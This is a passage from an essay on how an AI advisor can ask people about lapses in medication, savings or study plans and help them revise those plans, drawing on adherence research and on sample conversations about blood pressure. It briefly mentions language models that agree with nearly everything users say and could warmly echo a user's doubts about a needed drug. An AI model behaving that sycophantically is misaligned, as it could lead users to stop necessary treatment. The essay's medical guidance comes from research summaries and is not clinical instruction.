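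Other results vary. In a German survey by Munzert and Selb, 22% of people admitted meeting friends or acquaintances when asked directly, and 47% did when a later question used more forgiving wording. But Bursztyn and colleagues cite an online experiment on four sensitive topics, including driving under the influence, in which forgiving wording made no consistent difference. In another experiment, on sexual media, forgiving wording increased admissions only among people who scored high on a scale measuring the desire to make a good impression.

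Wagner and Miller's study is closest to an advisor's situation, and it had a record to check the answers against. Before asking about missed doses, an interviewer talked with 21 of the 30 patients for 5 to 10 minutes about how hard the treatment is and how normal lapses are. Among patients who had missed doses, 9 of the 12 who had this conversation admitted missing at least one, compared with 4 of the 6 who did not. The study was too small to rule out a useful effect, but a friendly introduction can't help patients who don't remember missing a dose.

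Forgiving wording has little downside if it is brief. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest fewer than 25 words and no moral language, because a long introduction draws attention to how sensitive the subject is. A long introduction may also lead people to admit to lapses because they think the questioner expects them. The Canadian results suggest that an advisor should put more effort into the answers it offers. After asking the dieter about weekends, for example, it could offer "about the same as weekdays," "a bit looser" and "I don't track them" as equally acceptable answers.

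### Giving a reason and a way out

Haynes and Sackett, who first defined compliance, developed a well-known question that combines several of these techniques. In the version that appears in *Is it possible to diagnose the therapeutic adherence of patients with COPD*, the interviewer begins, "People often have difficulty taking their pills for one reason or another." The interviewer then says they want to understand such problems better and asks whether the patient ever misses pills and, if so, how many a month.

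An advisor can give a more specific reason, because it knows how the answer would change its advice. It could tell the student that it is asking about evening work because a plan with three hours of study a night fails if the student works during two of them. The student then knows which facts are relevant and may also mention the late bus home. It could tell the user with high blood pressure that missed doses and a drug that doesn't work call for different changes. A reason like this also makes the question less accusatory, since it applies to anyone in the same position.

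Practitioners of motivational interviewing, a counseling style, ask permission before they ask a question. An AI advisor can do the same when the user may not expect the question. For example, someone who wants help with a budget might be startled by a question about alcohol. The advisor could say that spending on evenings out sometimes explains a shortfall like theirs, and ask whether they mind discussing it. Asking permission is less useful for routine questions, because it slows the conversation and can make an ordinary fact seem shameful.

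People also need to be able to decline to answer. In the 12-country survey, fewer than 0.5% of people skipped the questions, and only 4 of the 130 women in the HIV-prevention study declined to say whether they had overstated their adherence. This suggests that offering the option loses few answers, though it doesn't show that the option makes other answers more honest. An AI advisor can still help someone who declines. It could tell the dieter that they don't have to describe their weekends, and that it can suggest a plan that works without logging them. It shouldn't treat silence as an admission, because people also decline to answer because they want privacy or are impatient.

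### Why indirect methods don't help with one person

Survey researchers have cleverer ways to protect people who answer sensitive questions. In the randomized response technique, each person flips a coin in private. Those who get heads answer truthfully, and those who get tails say yes regardless. Suppose 100 people are asked whether they use illegal drugs, and 20 say no. About 50 people should have got heads, so about 30 of them said yes. The estimated rate of drug use is therefore 30 out of 50, or 60%.

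The technique is designed to estimate a rate for the group while revealing little about anyone who says yes. In this example, 80 people say yes, and about 20 of them have never used drugs but got tails, so a yes raises the probability that a particular person has used drugs only from 60% to 75%. If it raised the probability much further, the coin would no longer protect anyone. An advisor that needs to know whether this user skips tablets would learn less from an answer given with the coin than from an ordinary honest answer.

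A list experiment also hides individual answers. People in one random group report how many of three harmless statements are true of them, and people in another group do the same with a sensitive statement added to the list. If the averages are 1.8 and 2.3, about half of the second group must have counted the sensitive statement, but nobody can tell who did.

These methods can fail even for groups, because people get confused or distrust them. Bursztyn and colleagues cite experiments in which fewer than 23% of participants trusted randomized response to keep their answers anonymous, although most said they understood the instructions. *Pouring water into wine* tested a related technique on blood donation, which people have no reason to hide. It still produced higher figures than a direct question, which suggests some of the extra admissions in other studies came from people ticking boxes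 at random. A developer could use such methods, with care, to estimate how many users drop a plan. The advisor could use that rate as its starting estimate for a new user, then update it by asking them directly.

### How much an answer should change the estimate

Haynes and colleagues report in *Helping patients follow prescribed treatment* (2002) that when patients whose treatment isn't working are asked about missed doses, more than 50% of those with low adherence admit to missing some (the sensitivity of asking), and 87% of those who are adherent say they have missed none (its specificity). They recommend asking, "Have you missed any pills in the past week?"

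Suppose the sensitivity is 55%, and an advisor starts from a 40% chance that a user is nonadherent. Of 100 such users, 40 are nonadherent, of whom 22 admit it and 18 deny it. Of the 60 adherent users, about 8 report a missed dose and 52 do not. So 22 of the about 30 people who report missing doses are nonadherent, and an admission raises the probability from 40% to 74%. Among the about 70 who deny missing doses, 18 are nonadherent, so a denial lowers the probability only to 26%.

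The 8 adherent users who report a missed dose are answering truthfully. Someone who misses one tablet a week still takes 86% of their doses, which is above the usual 80% threshold for adherence. An admission is therefore a reason to ask how many doses the person misses. The answer is likely to be too low, since Haynes and colleagues note that even patients who admit to missing doses usually overstate how many they take.

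The result also depends heavily on the starting estimate. The table uses the same sensitivity and specificity throughout, though both could differ between groups of patients. The 8% starting estimate is the rate among the English general-practice patients with diabetes, and 50% is close to the rate in specialist clinics for resistant blood pressure.

| Probability of nonadherence before asking | After an admission | After a denial |
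|---|---|---|
| 8% | 27% | 4% |
| 40% | 74% | 26% |
| 50% | 81% | 34% |

If the starting estimate of nonadherence is 8%, someone who admits to missing a dose is still probably adherent overall. If it is 50%, a third of the people who deny missing any doses are nonadherent. These figures come from patients answering clinicians or researchers, so the same question from a chatbot could identify a larger or smaller share of nonadherent people.

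### What to do with a denial

Asking again after a denial adds little information, because a user who forgot or concealed missed doses the first time will probably do the same a minute later. If the second denial were independent evidence, it would lower the probability of missed doses from 26% to 15%. Asking again also shows the user that the advisor doesn't believe them.

A better approach is to find a next step that makes sense whether or not the denial is true. *Is this patient taking the treatment as prescribed?* (Stephenson, Rowe and colleagues, 1993) describes a 55-year-old man who takes phenytoin for seizures. The drug worked at first, but he now has a seizure every week and "resentfully denies" missing any doses. A doctor can measure the phenytoin in his blood. If the level is low, he may be missing doses, or the prescribed dose may be too small. Otherwise, the doctor needs to look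 for another cause. The test is useful either way, so an advisor can suggest it without judging whether he is telling the truth.

For the user with two blood-pressure drugs, the advisor could accept the answer and say that a third drug is then reasonable to discuss with the doctor. It could suggest taking the tablet boxes and some home readings to the appointment, and checking whether any other medicines, such as ibuprofen, might be raising the pressure. It could add that if the user misses any days, the doctor needs to know before raising a dose. This advice is useful to a user who takes every tablet, and a user who has been missing some can correct their answer later without admitting to a lie.

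How much the remaining 26% matters depends on what happens if the denial is false. A saver who wrongly says they never miss a transfer loses little if the advisor suggests an automatic one. Raising the drug dose of a patient who wrongly says they never miss a tablet is riskier, because the new dose may be too strong if they start taking every one. It makes sense to wait for refill records or a test before raising it.

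### Whether people tell machines more

People might be franker with a machine because it can't give them a disapproving look. Research on surveys partly supports this. In a Norwegian experiment that Bursztyn and colleagues cite, 4.2% of people interviewed by phone falsely claimed to have voted, compared with 2.8% of those who filled in a web form. Daoust and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found online surveys were the best way to get people to report undesirable behavior. The 21% of women who admitted they had overstated their adherence when talking to study staff made that admission on a computer, though nobody asked them the same question face to face.

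Asking by computer doesn't always make people more truthful. One of the studies that Bursztyn and colleagues compare checked answers to direct questions about social security fraud against official records. People underreported their fraud more in computer interviews than in face-to-face ones. They had legal consequences to fear whether or not an interviewer was present. A computer also doesn't help people who have forgotten what they did. In Wagner and Miller's study, 90% of patients said they were as comfortable telling their clinician about missed doses as telling a nurse, friend or relative.

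A chatbot also differs from a web form because it responds and can seem to care. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models*, cite research linking a stronger sense of social presence, the feeling of being with someone, to more self-disclosure. If so, people may confide in a chatbot partly because it seems human, whereas they might be frank with a form because it doesn't. A warm manner could then lead some users to tell more of the truth but make others fear being judged, as they might with a person. It also encourages people to disclose information without thinking about where it goes.

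### What disclosure can cost

When people in Levy and colleagues' surveys withheld more serious matters, such as depression and abuse, more than half of the time they said one reason was that they didn't want the information in their medical record. A chat may leave a record too, often with less legal protection. Liu and Liu explain that the main US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, generally covers health providers, insurers and companies working for them. Many consumer chatbots fall outside it. Users may still assume that a sympathetic advisor must keep what they say confidential, as a doctor must.

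Companies may keep conversations to improve their models or for other purposes. Liu and Liu warn that health chats can be combined with data from devices and purchases, then used for advertising or profiling, or sold by data brokers. Removing names gives limited protection because a long record of someone's habits can identify them. Liu and Liu cite OpenAI's figure of more than 230 million people asking ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, though Spivey gives that number for a whole year.

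Disclosing some facts also carries legal risk. If the police or an opponent in a lawsuit can obtain a chat, a frank answer about undeclared income or driving after drinking could harm the user far more than imperfect advice would. The company that holds the chats may also change its policies or be sold after the user has answered.

Models can misjudge such risks in the other direction. In *Behavioral Coherence*, Sharma, Mampally and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-5.4, answer questionnaires as 627 invented women who had had abortions. The models mostly answered as if the women would keep the abortion secret from friends and family, whatever their circumstances. Five reproductive health experts who reviewed the results said that advice about whom to tell depends on whether the person's relationships are safe, what legal risks they face and whom they trust. A model should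 ask about these before assuming that either secrecy or openness is best. It should also be careful about what it asks users to disclose, since answering a question about legal risk may itself be risky.

An advisor can reduce these risks by asking only for what it needs. To choose between savings plans, it needs to know how much money is left in a bad month, but not whether the rest went to gambling or a relative's bail. For the user with high blood pressure, it needs only the number of missed days and any side effects, not names, dates or the clinic's address. When a question touches on something illegal, the advisor should say before the user answers that the chat may be stored and that a lawyer or doctor may be able to offer confidentiality that it can't. Some users will then say less, and the advisor will have to plan with less information.

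## Agreeing on a workable plan and revising it

After an advisor learns that a person works late shifts or skips tablets, it still has to help them decide what to do. If the person prefers not to share such details, the plan has to work without them. Medical trials show that people make better-informed choices when they take part in the decision, but the evidence that they are then more likely to follow the plan is less clear.

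### Making the choice together

*A three-talk model for shared decision making* (Elwyn, Durand and colleagues, 2017) divides the conversation between clinician and patient into three parts. In team talk, the clinician explains that there is a choice to make, offers support and asks about the patient's goals. A sample phrase is "Let's work as a team to make a decision that suits you best." In option talk, the clinician and patient compare the alternatives, including their harms and benefits. In decision talk, the clinician asks what matters most to the patient, who now understands the choices, and they choose an option that fits those preferences.

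The same steps work for the saver who wants $6,000 in a year and whose last three budgets failed. The advisor could first say there are several ways to do this and ask what the money is for. It could then compare a manual transfer of $500 a month, which reaches the goal if the saver never misses one, with an automatic transfer of $300 a month, which saves $3,600. If the saver says they care most about not giving up again, they may choose the smaller transfer. The advisor can say it thinks the smaller transfer is the better choice, but it should still present the larger one and state the $2,400 difference plainly.

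Elwyn and colleagues stress that the steps need not come in a fixed order, and that clinicians often spread them over several visits to give patients time to think. A chatbot user can also come back the next day, so an advisor doesn't need to finish a plan in its first reply. Some patients want to know their options without taking full responsibility for the choice. An advisor can still share the decision with such a person by recommending an option and explaining why.

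The model came out of a long consultation, mostly with clinicians and researchers. Only 7 of the 153 people who completed one of the consultation's surveys described themselves as patients. The model also covers only the steps up to the decision, while most difficulties with adherence start after it.

### Whether shared decisions improve adherence

*Shared treatment decision making improves adherence and outcomes in poorly controlled asthma* (Wilson and colleagues, 2010), one of the most encouraging trials, randomly assigned 612 adults to three groups. In the first, a clinician and the patient negotiated a treatment that took account of the patient's goals and preferences. In the second, the clinician chose the treatment without asking about these. Both groups had the same asthma education, two meetings and three short phone calls, while the third group had usual care. The table shows the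 share of the following year covered by the medicine patients collected.

| Who decided on the treatment | All controller medicines | Long-acting beta-agonists |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician and patient together | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Clinician | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Usual care | 0.46 | 0.40 |

Sharing the decision raised adherence to controller medicines by 0.21 of a year's supply compared with usual care, but adherence also rose by 0.13 when the clinician decided. The education and extra attention therefore seem to account for more than half of the improvement. The remaining 0.08, about 29 days' supply a year, is the best estimate of what the negotiation added. Patients who shared the decision also had better asthma control and lung function than those in usual care, but not significantly better than those whose clinician decided.

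Other trials do not show a clear overall benefit. In *Shared decision-making for people with asthma*, Kew, Malik and colleagues (2017) found only four suitable trials, including this one, and judged them too different to combine. Adherence improved in two. In *Interventions to support shared decision making for medication therapy*, Mathijssen, van den Bemt and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 trials in long-term conditions and concluded that the evidence pointed to no effect on adherence. A meta-analysis of 16 diabetes studies, cited in *Improving medication adherence in type 2 diabetes*, also found little sign of a link.

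*Shared Decision-Making in Cardiovascular Risk Factor Management* (Elias, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is the review closest to the blood-pressure case. It covers 57 trials on conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes. Adherence improved in 3 of the 18 studies that measured it, though this count could hide a small benefit if many of the trials were too small to detect it. Across ten trials, the average difference in systolic pressure was 0.02 points, which is effectively zero, but long-term blood sugar fell slightly. Elias and colleagues rated none of the studies as good, and about a third of them tested a single session, which may be too little to affect something people have to do every day.

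Decision aids, often booklets or websites, set out the options and help people work out what they care about. The latest Cochrane review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), pools 209 studies with 107,698 participants. People who used an aid scored about 12 points higher on a 100-point knowledge scale and were probably 75% more likely to make an informed choice that matched their values, but they did not regret their decisions any less. The reviewers also planned to assess adherence but concluded that it needs further study.

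Sharing a decision may help more when the person has to act only once. In *Effects of nurse-led shared decision-making support based on a decision aid*, a trial of patients with small lung growths, 73.3% of those who had the support completed at least one recommended test, compared with 48.9% of the others. Sharing a decision also changes intentions more readily than daily habits. In *Shared decision-making endorses intention to follow through treatment or vaccination recommendations*, a survey of 1,610 Finnish pensioners, people expected to follow advice more closely when they had shared in the decision, but the survey did not measure whether they followed it.

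An advisor should still choose the plan with the user, because it is the user's life and a shared choice is more likely to suit them. Comparing options also gives the user an easy chance to object. In Levy and colleagues' surveys, people withheld disagreement with a clinician's advice more often than anything else. But an advisor should not assume that a user who chose the plan will follow it.

### Drawing out the person's own reasons

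Shared decision-making works best when people know roughly what they want. Many people want conflicting things, like a smoker who wants to quit but also enjoys smoking. William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed motivational interviewing for such people, originally for problem drinkers. The counselor helps the person voice their own reasons for changing rather than supplying reasons for them.

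Much of the technique is reflecting, which means restating what the person said or seems to mean so they can confirm or correct it. If the user with high blood pressure says the tablets are pointless, the advisor might reply, "You feel no different on the days you skip them, so it's hard to see what they do." This restates the user's view without agreeing with it. The advisor can then ask whether the user wants to hear why doctors treat a condition that causes so few symptoms.

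To draw out a person's reasons for changing, a counselor might ask how important the change is to them on a scale from 0 to 10. If they say 4, the counselor asks why they didn't say 1. People answer with reasons for the change, whereas asking "why not 10?" invites reasons against it.

Miller and Rollnick call the urge to correct people the righting reflex. It can backfire, because someone who is undecided may respond to an argument for one side by defending the other. *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Problem Drinking* (Miller, Benefield and Tonigan, 1993) found that the more a therapist confronted a client, the more the client was drinking a year later (a correlation of 0.65). Therapists may have been more confrontational with clients who were less willing to change, so the confrontation may not have caused all of the extra drinking.

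Motivational interviewing has shown modest benefits in trials. In *Motivational interviewing in medical care settings*, Lundahl, Moleni and colleagues (2013) pooled 48 trials and found that it raised the odds of a good outcome by about 55%. In *Motivational Interviewing Improves Medication Adherence*, Palacio, Garay and colleagues (2016) found that patients who received it were 17% more likely to take their medicine as prescribed. If 50 out of 100 patients would otherwise do so, about 58 would with motivational interviewing.

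Zhu, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed 97 exercise trials in *Effectiveness of behavioural interventions with motivational interviewing on physical activity outcomes in adults*. Programs that included motivational interviewing added the equivalent of about 1,300 steps a day. The gain faded, with no evidence of benefit after a year, and these programs did no better than programs of similar intensity without motivational interviewing. As in the asthma trial, some of the benefit may come from regular attention.

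Language models can imitate the style of motivational interviewing well. In *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (Mahmood, Ali and colleagues, 2025), 106 smokers talked to a chatbot designed to use it. An automated assessment found that 98% of the chatbot's statements were consistent with motivational interviewing, a higher share than for human counselors, although participants rated its empathy below that of typical human counselors. A week later, the smokers' confidence that they could quit had risen by an average of 1.7 points on a scale from 0 to 10. However, the study had no control group, and greater confidence does not necessarily lead to quitting.

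The style is also risky for models that already support nearly everything users say, as the models in Kumar and colleagues' study did. Such a model could reflect a user's doubts about a necessary drug so warmly that the user takes this as permission to stop taking it. An advisor that reflects a mistaken belief should also give the correct information in the same reply or, if nothing urgent depends on it, ask whether the user wants it.

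### Making the plan easier to follow

Even a motivated person has to find time for the plan and remember it, so one remedy is to ask for less. *A systematic review of the associations between dose regimens and medication compliance* (Claxton, Cramer and Pierce, 2001) compared studies that tracked doses with electronic monitors. Patients took on average 79% of their doses when they had one a day, 69% with two, 65% with three and 51% with four. People on four doses a day may differ in other ways, such as being more ill, so the number of doses may not explain the whole difference. An advisor cannot simplify a prescription, but it can suggest asking the prescriber whether a once-daily version exists. It can simplify a study plan directly. The student with the warehouse job might do better with two short sessions on free evenings than with a timetable they abandon in the first week.

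An if-then plan, which psychologists call an implementation intention, ties an action to a cue the person will meet anyway. "If I have put the kettle on in the morning, then I will take my tablet" leaves less to remember than "I will take my tablet every day." *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2024), the latest large meta-analysis, combined 642 tests of such plans and found average effects of 0.27 to 0.66 standard deviations, depending on the kind of outcome. The effects were larger when people strongly wanted to reach the goal, put the plan in if-then form and rehearsed it.

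*Enhancing antiepileptic drug adherence* (Brown, Sheeran and Reuber, 2009) tested the method on people with epilepsy. Patients in one group wrote down when and where they would take their tablets. Over the next month, according to electronic pill bottles, they took 93% of their doses, compared with 79% in the control group. They took 79% of doses on schedule, compared with 55% in the control group. Like an alarm, an if-then plan mainly helps people who forget, so it would do little for the user with the cough.

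A plan should also state what happens after a missed step, because people often treat one lapse as the end of the plan. Sharif and Shu (2017) tested a remedy in *The Benefits of Emergency Reserves*. They paid people to do a tedious online task and gave them one of three goals: seven days a week, five days a week, or seven days a week with two emergency days they could skip. The group with emergency days also needed only five days to succeed, but 53% of them reached their goal, compared with 26% of the five-day group and 21% of the seven-day group without emergency days. People seem to aim for the harder goal and save the skips for when they need them.

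The fallback should be specific. For the saver, it might be "if the $300 would leave me short this month, I'll move $50 and go back to $300 next month." For a missed dose of medicine, the advisor should refer the person to the leaflet or a pharmacist, because the right answer depends on the drug and doubling up can be dangerous.

Some people want a stronger commitment. For *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) worked with a bank in the Philippines that offered some customers an account they could not withdraw from until they reached a date or amount they had chosen. Only 28% opened one, but after a year, savings among everyone offered the account had grown by 81 percentage points more than in the control group. Such accounts help some people, but an advisor has no reason to impose them on everyone when only a minority wanted them.

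If a user asks an AI advisor to hold them to something, the two should agree on what that means. The saver could ask it to check each payday that the transfer went through, and to remind them what they are saving for if they propose canceling it. They should also agree on how to end the arrangement. The advisor may repeat the saver's reasons once, but should then help them cancel.

### Checking in after the plan starts

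An early check catches problems before they turn into habits. In England's New Medicine Service, a pharmacist talks to patients one or two weeks after they start a drug, and again two or three weeks later. In *Supporting adherence for people starting a new medication for a long-term condition through community pharmacies*, Elliott, Boyd and colleagues (2016) found that after ten weeks 71% of patients in the service reported being adherent, compared with 61% of those without it. Both figures are probably too high because they are self-reported.

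A good first week is weak evidence that the plan will still work in the third month, so at least one check should come later. The advisor can use the user's history to choose when. The saver's past budgets have failed by the second month, so it makes sense to ask in week five, however week one goes. If the advisor cannot start a conversation, the user can put the date in their calendar and return to the chat then.

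At a check-in, the advisor needs to know which steps the person took, what got in the way, whether the steps worked, and whether the person still wants the goal. It doesn't need a full diary. *A Framework for Longitudinal Health AI Agents* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that most current systems treat a goal as either completed or not, and that an advisor should also track partial progress and setbacks. If a student managed three of five sessions, the advisor would build on those three rather than restart the timetable. The framework is a design proposal that Lin and colleagues have not tested in a trial.

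The right response to a lapse depends on its cause. If the student missed one evening because of a migraine, the plan can stay as it is. If every missed session followed a late shift, the sessions need to move. If the student forgot, a better cue may help. If the student has come to doubt the plan, reminders will only annoy them, and the advisor and student should go back to comparing options. Lin and colleagues add that an advisor should revise its assumptions, such as a belief that the student lacks motivation, when the evidence contradicts them.

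Making it easy to resume after a lapse also helps. Milkman, Gromet and colleagues (2021), in *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science*, tested 54 four-week programs on 61,293 members of an American gym chain. The most effective program gave members a bonus worth nine cents for returning after a missed workout, and raised visits by 27%, though its top rank was probably due in part to luck. Only 8% of the programs had a measurable effect after they ended, so support may have to continue for as long as the person wants to maintain the behavior.

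Check-ins can easily turn into surveillance, for example if an advisor reads bank transactions to see whether the saver has been spending, or infers from the time of a message that the student is not at their desk. In an agreed check-in, the person knows what the advisor will ask, when it will ask, and who else can see the answers. They can skip a question or stop the check-ins without losing access to help. Agreeing to one use of data does not permit others. A saver may let the advisor see an account to avoid reporting each transfer, without agreeing to comments on their restaurant bills. If an employer or insurer receives the results, people have a reason to hide their lapses, and the advisor loses information it needs to improve the plan.

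### What AI coaches have achieved

A few trials show that automated coaching can match or improve on ordinary care. In *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*, Mathioudakis and colleagues (2025) randomly referred 368 adults at risk of diabetes to a program led by an app or by human coaches. After a year, 31.7% of the app group and 31.9% of the human-coached group had met targets for weight, activity or blood sugar. More people in the app group started the program. The app adjusted its notifications to users' behavior but did not hold open-ended conversations, so the result may not apply to chatbots.

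Nayak and colleagues (2023) tested a voice assistant in a trial of 32 people with diabetes who were starting or adjusting insulin (*Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*). The assistant asked about their blood sugar and insulin use each day and told them how to change the dose. Over eight weeks, adherence to insulin averaged 83% with the assistant and 50% without it. The trial was small, but it shows a useful way to divide the work. Clinicians set each patient's dosing protocol in advance, and the assistant followed it rather than making up its own doses.

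There is much less evidence about language models. *Behavior Change Content and Implementation of Large Language Model–Driven Conversational Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of chatbots for conditions such as diabetes, obesity and high blood pressure, looking for 93 standard techniques for changing behavior. Instruction on how to do something appeared in 79% of the studies and information about health consequences in 71%, but goals and planning appeared in only three (8%). Two of the 38 included problem solving, and two included planning when and how to act.

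Most of these chatbots therefore explain what to do without helping people fit it into their lives. The true shares may be higher, because Zhao and colleagues counted only techniques they could confirm, and only 13 of the studies fully reported the instructions given to the model. The review covers work published up to November 2025, so it misses the newest systems. Half of the studies were technical evaluations. Only four reported any change in people's behavior, and only three reported an objective measure of health. Most of these were small or short, so nobody yet knows whether long-term coaching by a language model improves health.

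### Two conversations about blood pressure

The user with high blood pressure has asked what to try next. The advisor has asked on how many of the last seven days they took both tablets, and whether anything about the tablets bothered them.

In the first version, the user answers, "Three, maybe. The cough keeps me awake, and by evening my ankles are like balloons." The advisor replies, "So treating your blood pressure has meant losing sleep. With four days missed, we can't tell yet whether these drugs work for you, so I'm no longer sure a third one should be the next step. Tablets like yours can cause both the cough and the swelling, and your doctor may be able to switch you to different ones. What matters most to you in a new treatment?"

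"Sleeping," the user writes. "And not taking even more pills." The advisor offers to draft a message to the doctor: "I have taken both tablets only about three days a week because of a cough and swollen ankles. Could we look at alternatives, ideally without adding more tablets?" It adds, "Please ask the doctor or a pharmacist today how to take your current tablets in the meantime. Don't change the dose yourself or double up after missed days. If your lips, face or tongue swell, or you have trouble breathing, call an ambulance."

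The user agrees to send the message and to measure their blood pressure at home. They settle on a cue, "if I've sat down to breakfast, then I'll take a reading first," and will note beside each reading whether they took the tablets the day before. If the clinic hasn't replied in two days, the user will phone. The advisor asks whether they would like to check in afterward. The user chooses the following Friday, and the two agree that the advisor will ask only what the doctor decided and how the new plan is going.

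In the second version, the user answers, "I'd rather not get into that." The advisor says, "You don't need to tell me. Your doctor will need to know how you've been getting on with your current tablets before adding or increasing anything, so I'd start with a review of those. If side effects are ever a problem, there are often alternatives." The advisor doesn't say that the user must have been skipping tablets or recommend a stronger drug.

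The advisor offers a different draft: "My blood pressure is still high. Before we add anything, I'd like to go over how I'm getting on with my two current medicines." The user can send this without admitting to anything and decide later how much to tell the doctor. The advisor suggests bringing the tablet boxes, home readings and a list of any other medicines. It gives the same warnings about changing doses and facial swelling, and offers to check in after the appointment. The user declines, and the advisor says they can come back whenever they like.

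## When advisors wrongly presume that people will not comply

When the user with high blood pressure declines to say whether they skip tablets, an advisor could rely on its expectations of people like them. Doctors and officials have often done the same, and have sometimes withheld or supervised treatment as a result. Researchers later tested these expectations in three well-known cases, involving HIV, hepatitis C and tuberculosis.

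### HIV treatment in sub-Saharan Africa

By 2001, combinations of antiretroviral drugs were keeping people with HIV alive in rich countries, but few people in sub-Saharan Africa could get them. Andrew Natsios, who ran the US Agency for International Development, told Congress that Africa lacked the doctors and roads for such treatment, and that Africans could not take the drugs on schedule because they "do not use western means for telling time." Attaran (2007) quotes this testimony in *Adherence to HAART*, along with a similar claim by World Bank and Thai officials that most poor people could not adhere to the treatment.

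*Adherence to antiretroviral therapy in sub-Saharan Africa and North America* (Mills, Nachega and colleagues, 2006) pooled 27 African studies with 12,116 patients and 31 North American studies with 17,573. It estimated that 77% of the African patients adhered adequately to treatment, compared with 55% of the North Americans. In a statement from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2006), Mills said that the expectation of poor adherence had been a rationale for delaying treatment, and that Africans would have received the drugs earlier if policymakers had followed the evidence.

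The review is better evidence against Natsios's claim than for the idea that Africans adhere better. About two thirds of the studies on each continent relied on patients' own reports, results varied widely between studies, and 18 of the 27 African studies were available only as conference abstracts. The first Africans to get treatment may also have been unusually determined or well supported.

Some of the caution was justified. *Patient Retention in Antiretroviral Therapy Programs in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Rosen, Fox and Gill, 2007) found that programs kept only about 60% of their patients for two years. Most of the rest had died or lost contact with the clinic, so studies of how well current patients take their tablets leave them out. But clocks had little to do with the problem. Attaran cites a review in which lack of money, which donors could help relieve, was by far the most important obstacle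 for patients in developing countries.

### Hepatitis C in people who inject drugs

Hepatitis C is a liver infection that often spreads through shared needles. In 1997, an expert panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health advised doctors to delay treatment until patients had gone at least six months without using illegal drugs. Years later, doctors still sometimes withheld treatment because they feared that patients would not take it as prescribed or would be reinfected, according to *Adherence to response-guided pegylated interferon and ribavirin for people who inject drugs*.

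Doubts that people who inject drugs would adhere to hepatitis C treatment were easier to understand when treatment meant months of interferon injections that could cause severe depression. Even so, *Treatment of hepatitis C virus infection among people who are actively injecting drugs* (Aspinall et al., 2013) found that interferon-based treatment cured about 56% of these patients, a rate similar to that in other groups.

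From about 2014, doctors could instead prescribe tablets for 8 to 12 weeks, with few side effects. In the SIMPLIFY trial, Grebely and colleagues (2018) gave the tablets to 103 people who had injected drugs in the previous six months, and cured 94%. About a third took less than 90% of their doses, and the tablets cured them just as often. Doctors who expected missed doses were partly right, but the missed doses mattered much less than they feared.

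People who join a trial may be more reliable than those who don't, and SIMPLIFY had no comparison group. A larger American trial, HERO, had less impressive results. Litwin and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned people who had recently injected drugs either to have staff watch them take their tablets or to have a patient navigator guide them through the health system. Among those who started treatment, 74% of the first group and 76% of the second had a confirmed cure. These figures count people who never came back for the final test as not cured, so the true rates were probably higher, though losing touch with patients is clearly a problem.

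Heo, Pericot-Valverde and colleagues (2022), in *More intensive hepatitis C virus care models promote adherence*, found that people who were still using drugs adhered better to treatment with more intensive care. Expecting these patients to miss doses was therefore a good reason to offer them more support, not to refuse them treatment. Patients can also catch the virus again even if they take every tablet, so they need clean needles and repeat testing.

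### Watching people take tuberculosis drugs

Treatment for tuberculosis usually takes at least six months, and people often feel well long before it ends. If they stop early, the disease can return, infect others and become resistant to the drugs. From the 1990s, the World Health Organization promoted directly observed therapy, in which a health worker or another person watches the patient swallow each dose. The policy covered patients in general, including those who would have taken the drugs unsupervised.

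Karumbi and Garner (2015), in *Directly observed therapy for treating tuberculosis*, reviewed 11 randomized trials with 5,662 participants. In the trials that measured cure, patients who were watched taking their medicine were about 8% more likely to be cured, but chance could easily explain the difference. If 60 of every 100 unsupervised patients would be cured, the best estimate with supervision is about 65, with a plausible range of 55 to 76. Pasipanodya and Gumbo (2013), in *A Meta-Analysis of Self-Administered vs Directly Observed Therapy*, found no advantage for supervision in preventing treatment failure, relapse or drug resistance.

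In a South African trial, Zwarenstein and colleagues (1998) found that among patients who had been treated for tuberculosis before, treatment succeeded for 74% of those who took the drugs on their own and 42% of those who took them while a nurse or other observer watched. One might expect supervision to help this group most. The subgroup was small, so the true difference may be much smaller. But having to attend a clinic every day can itself be an obstacle, especially for people who might lose wages by going.

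Other studies are more favorable to directly observed treatment. *Impact of Community-Based DOT on Tuberculosis Treatment Outcomes* pooled one trial and two observational studies in which observers worked in the patients' communities, and found a 24% higher chance of cure. *Directly Observed Therapy and Improved Tuberculosis Treatment Outcomes in Thailand* followed 8,031 patients and found that those with an observer did better. The Thai study did not assign patients at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But *Adherence interventions and outcomes of tuberculosis treatment*, a 2018 review, found a small benefit even in randomized trials, where treatment was about 6% less likely to succeed when patients took the drugs unsupervised.

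Supervision therefore seems to help somewhat in some settings, and the danger to other people strengthens the case for it. An AI advisor that demanded daily proof from every saver or student would lack that justification, and the people who least need watching would bear much of the burden.

### How well clinicians predict adherence

Even doctors who know their patients are poor judges of whether they comply. In *Predicting compliance with a regimen of digoxin therapy in family practice* (1980), Gilbert and colleagues asked family doctors which of their own patients were taking a heart drug as prescribed. The doctors did no better than chance.

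*Provider assessment of adherence to HIV antiretroviral therapy* (Bangsberg et al., 2001) compared clinicians' estimates of adherence with patients' own reports, among patients who were homeless or in unstable housing. Researchers measured adherence by making surprise visits to count the patients' remaining pills. The clinicians' estimates accounted for 26% of the variation in adherence, while the patients' answers about the last three days accounted for 72%. Asking the patients was much more informative than relying on the clinicians' impressions, though the study was small and the patients may have answered more honestly because they knew their adherence was being studied.

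Clinicians also make both errors, wrongly presuming that some patients will comply and that others will not. Doctors treating US veterans often failed to recognize that patients had gone without their blood-pressure drugs. Other doctors expect nonadherence from particular groups.

### Expectations that vary with race and class

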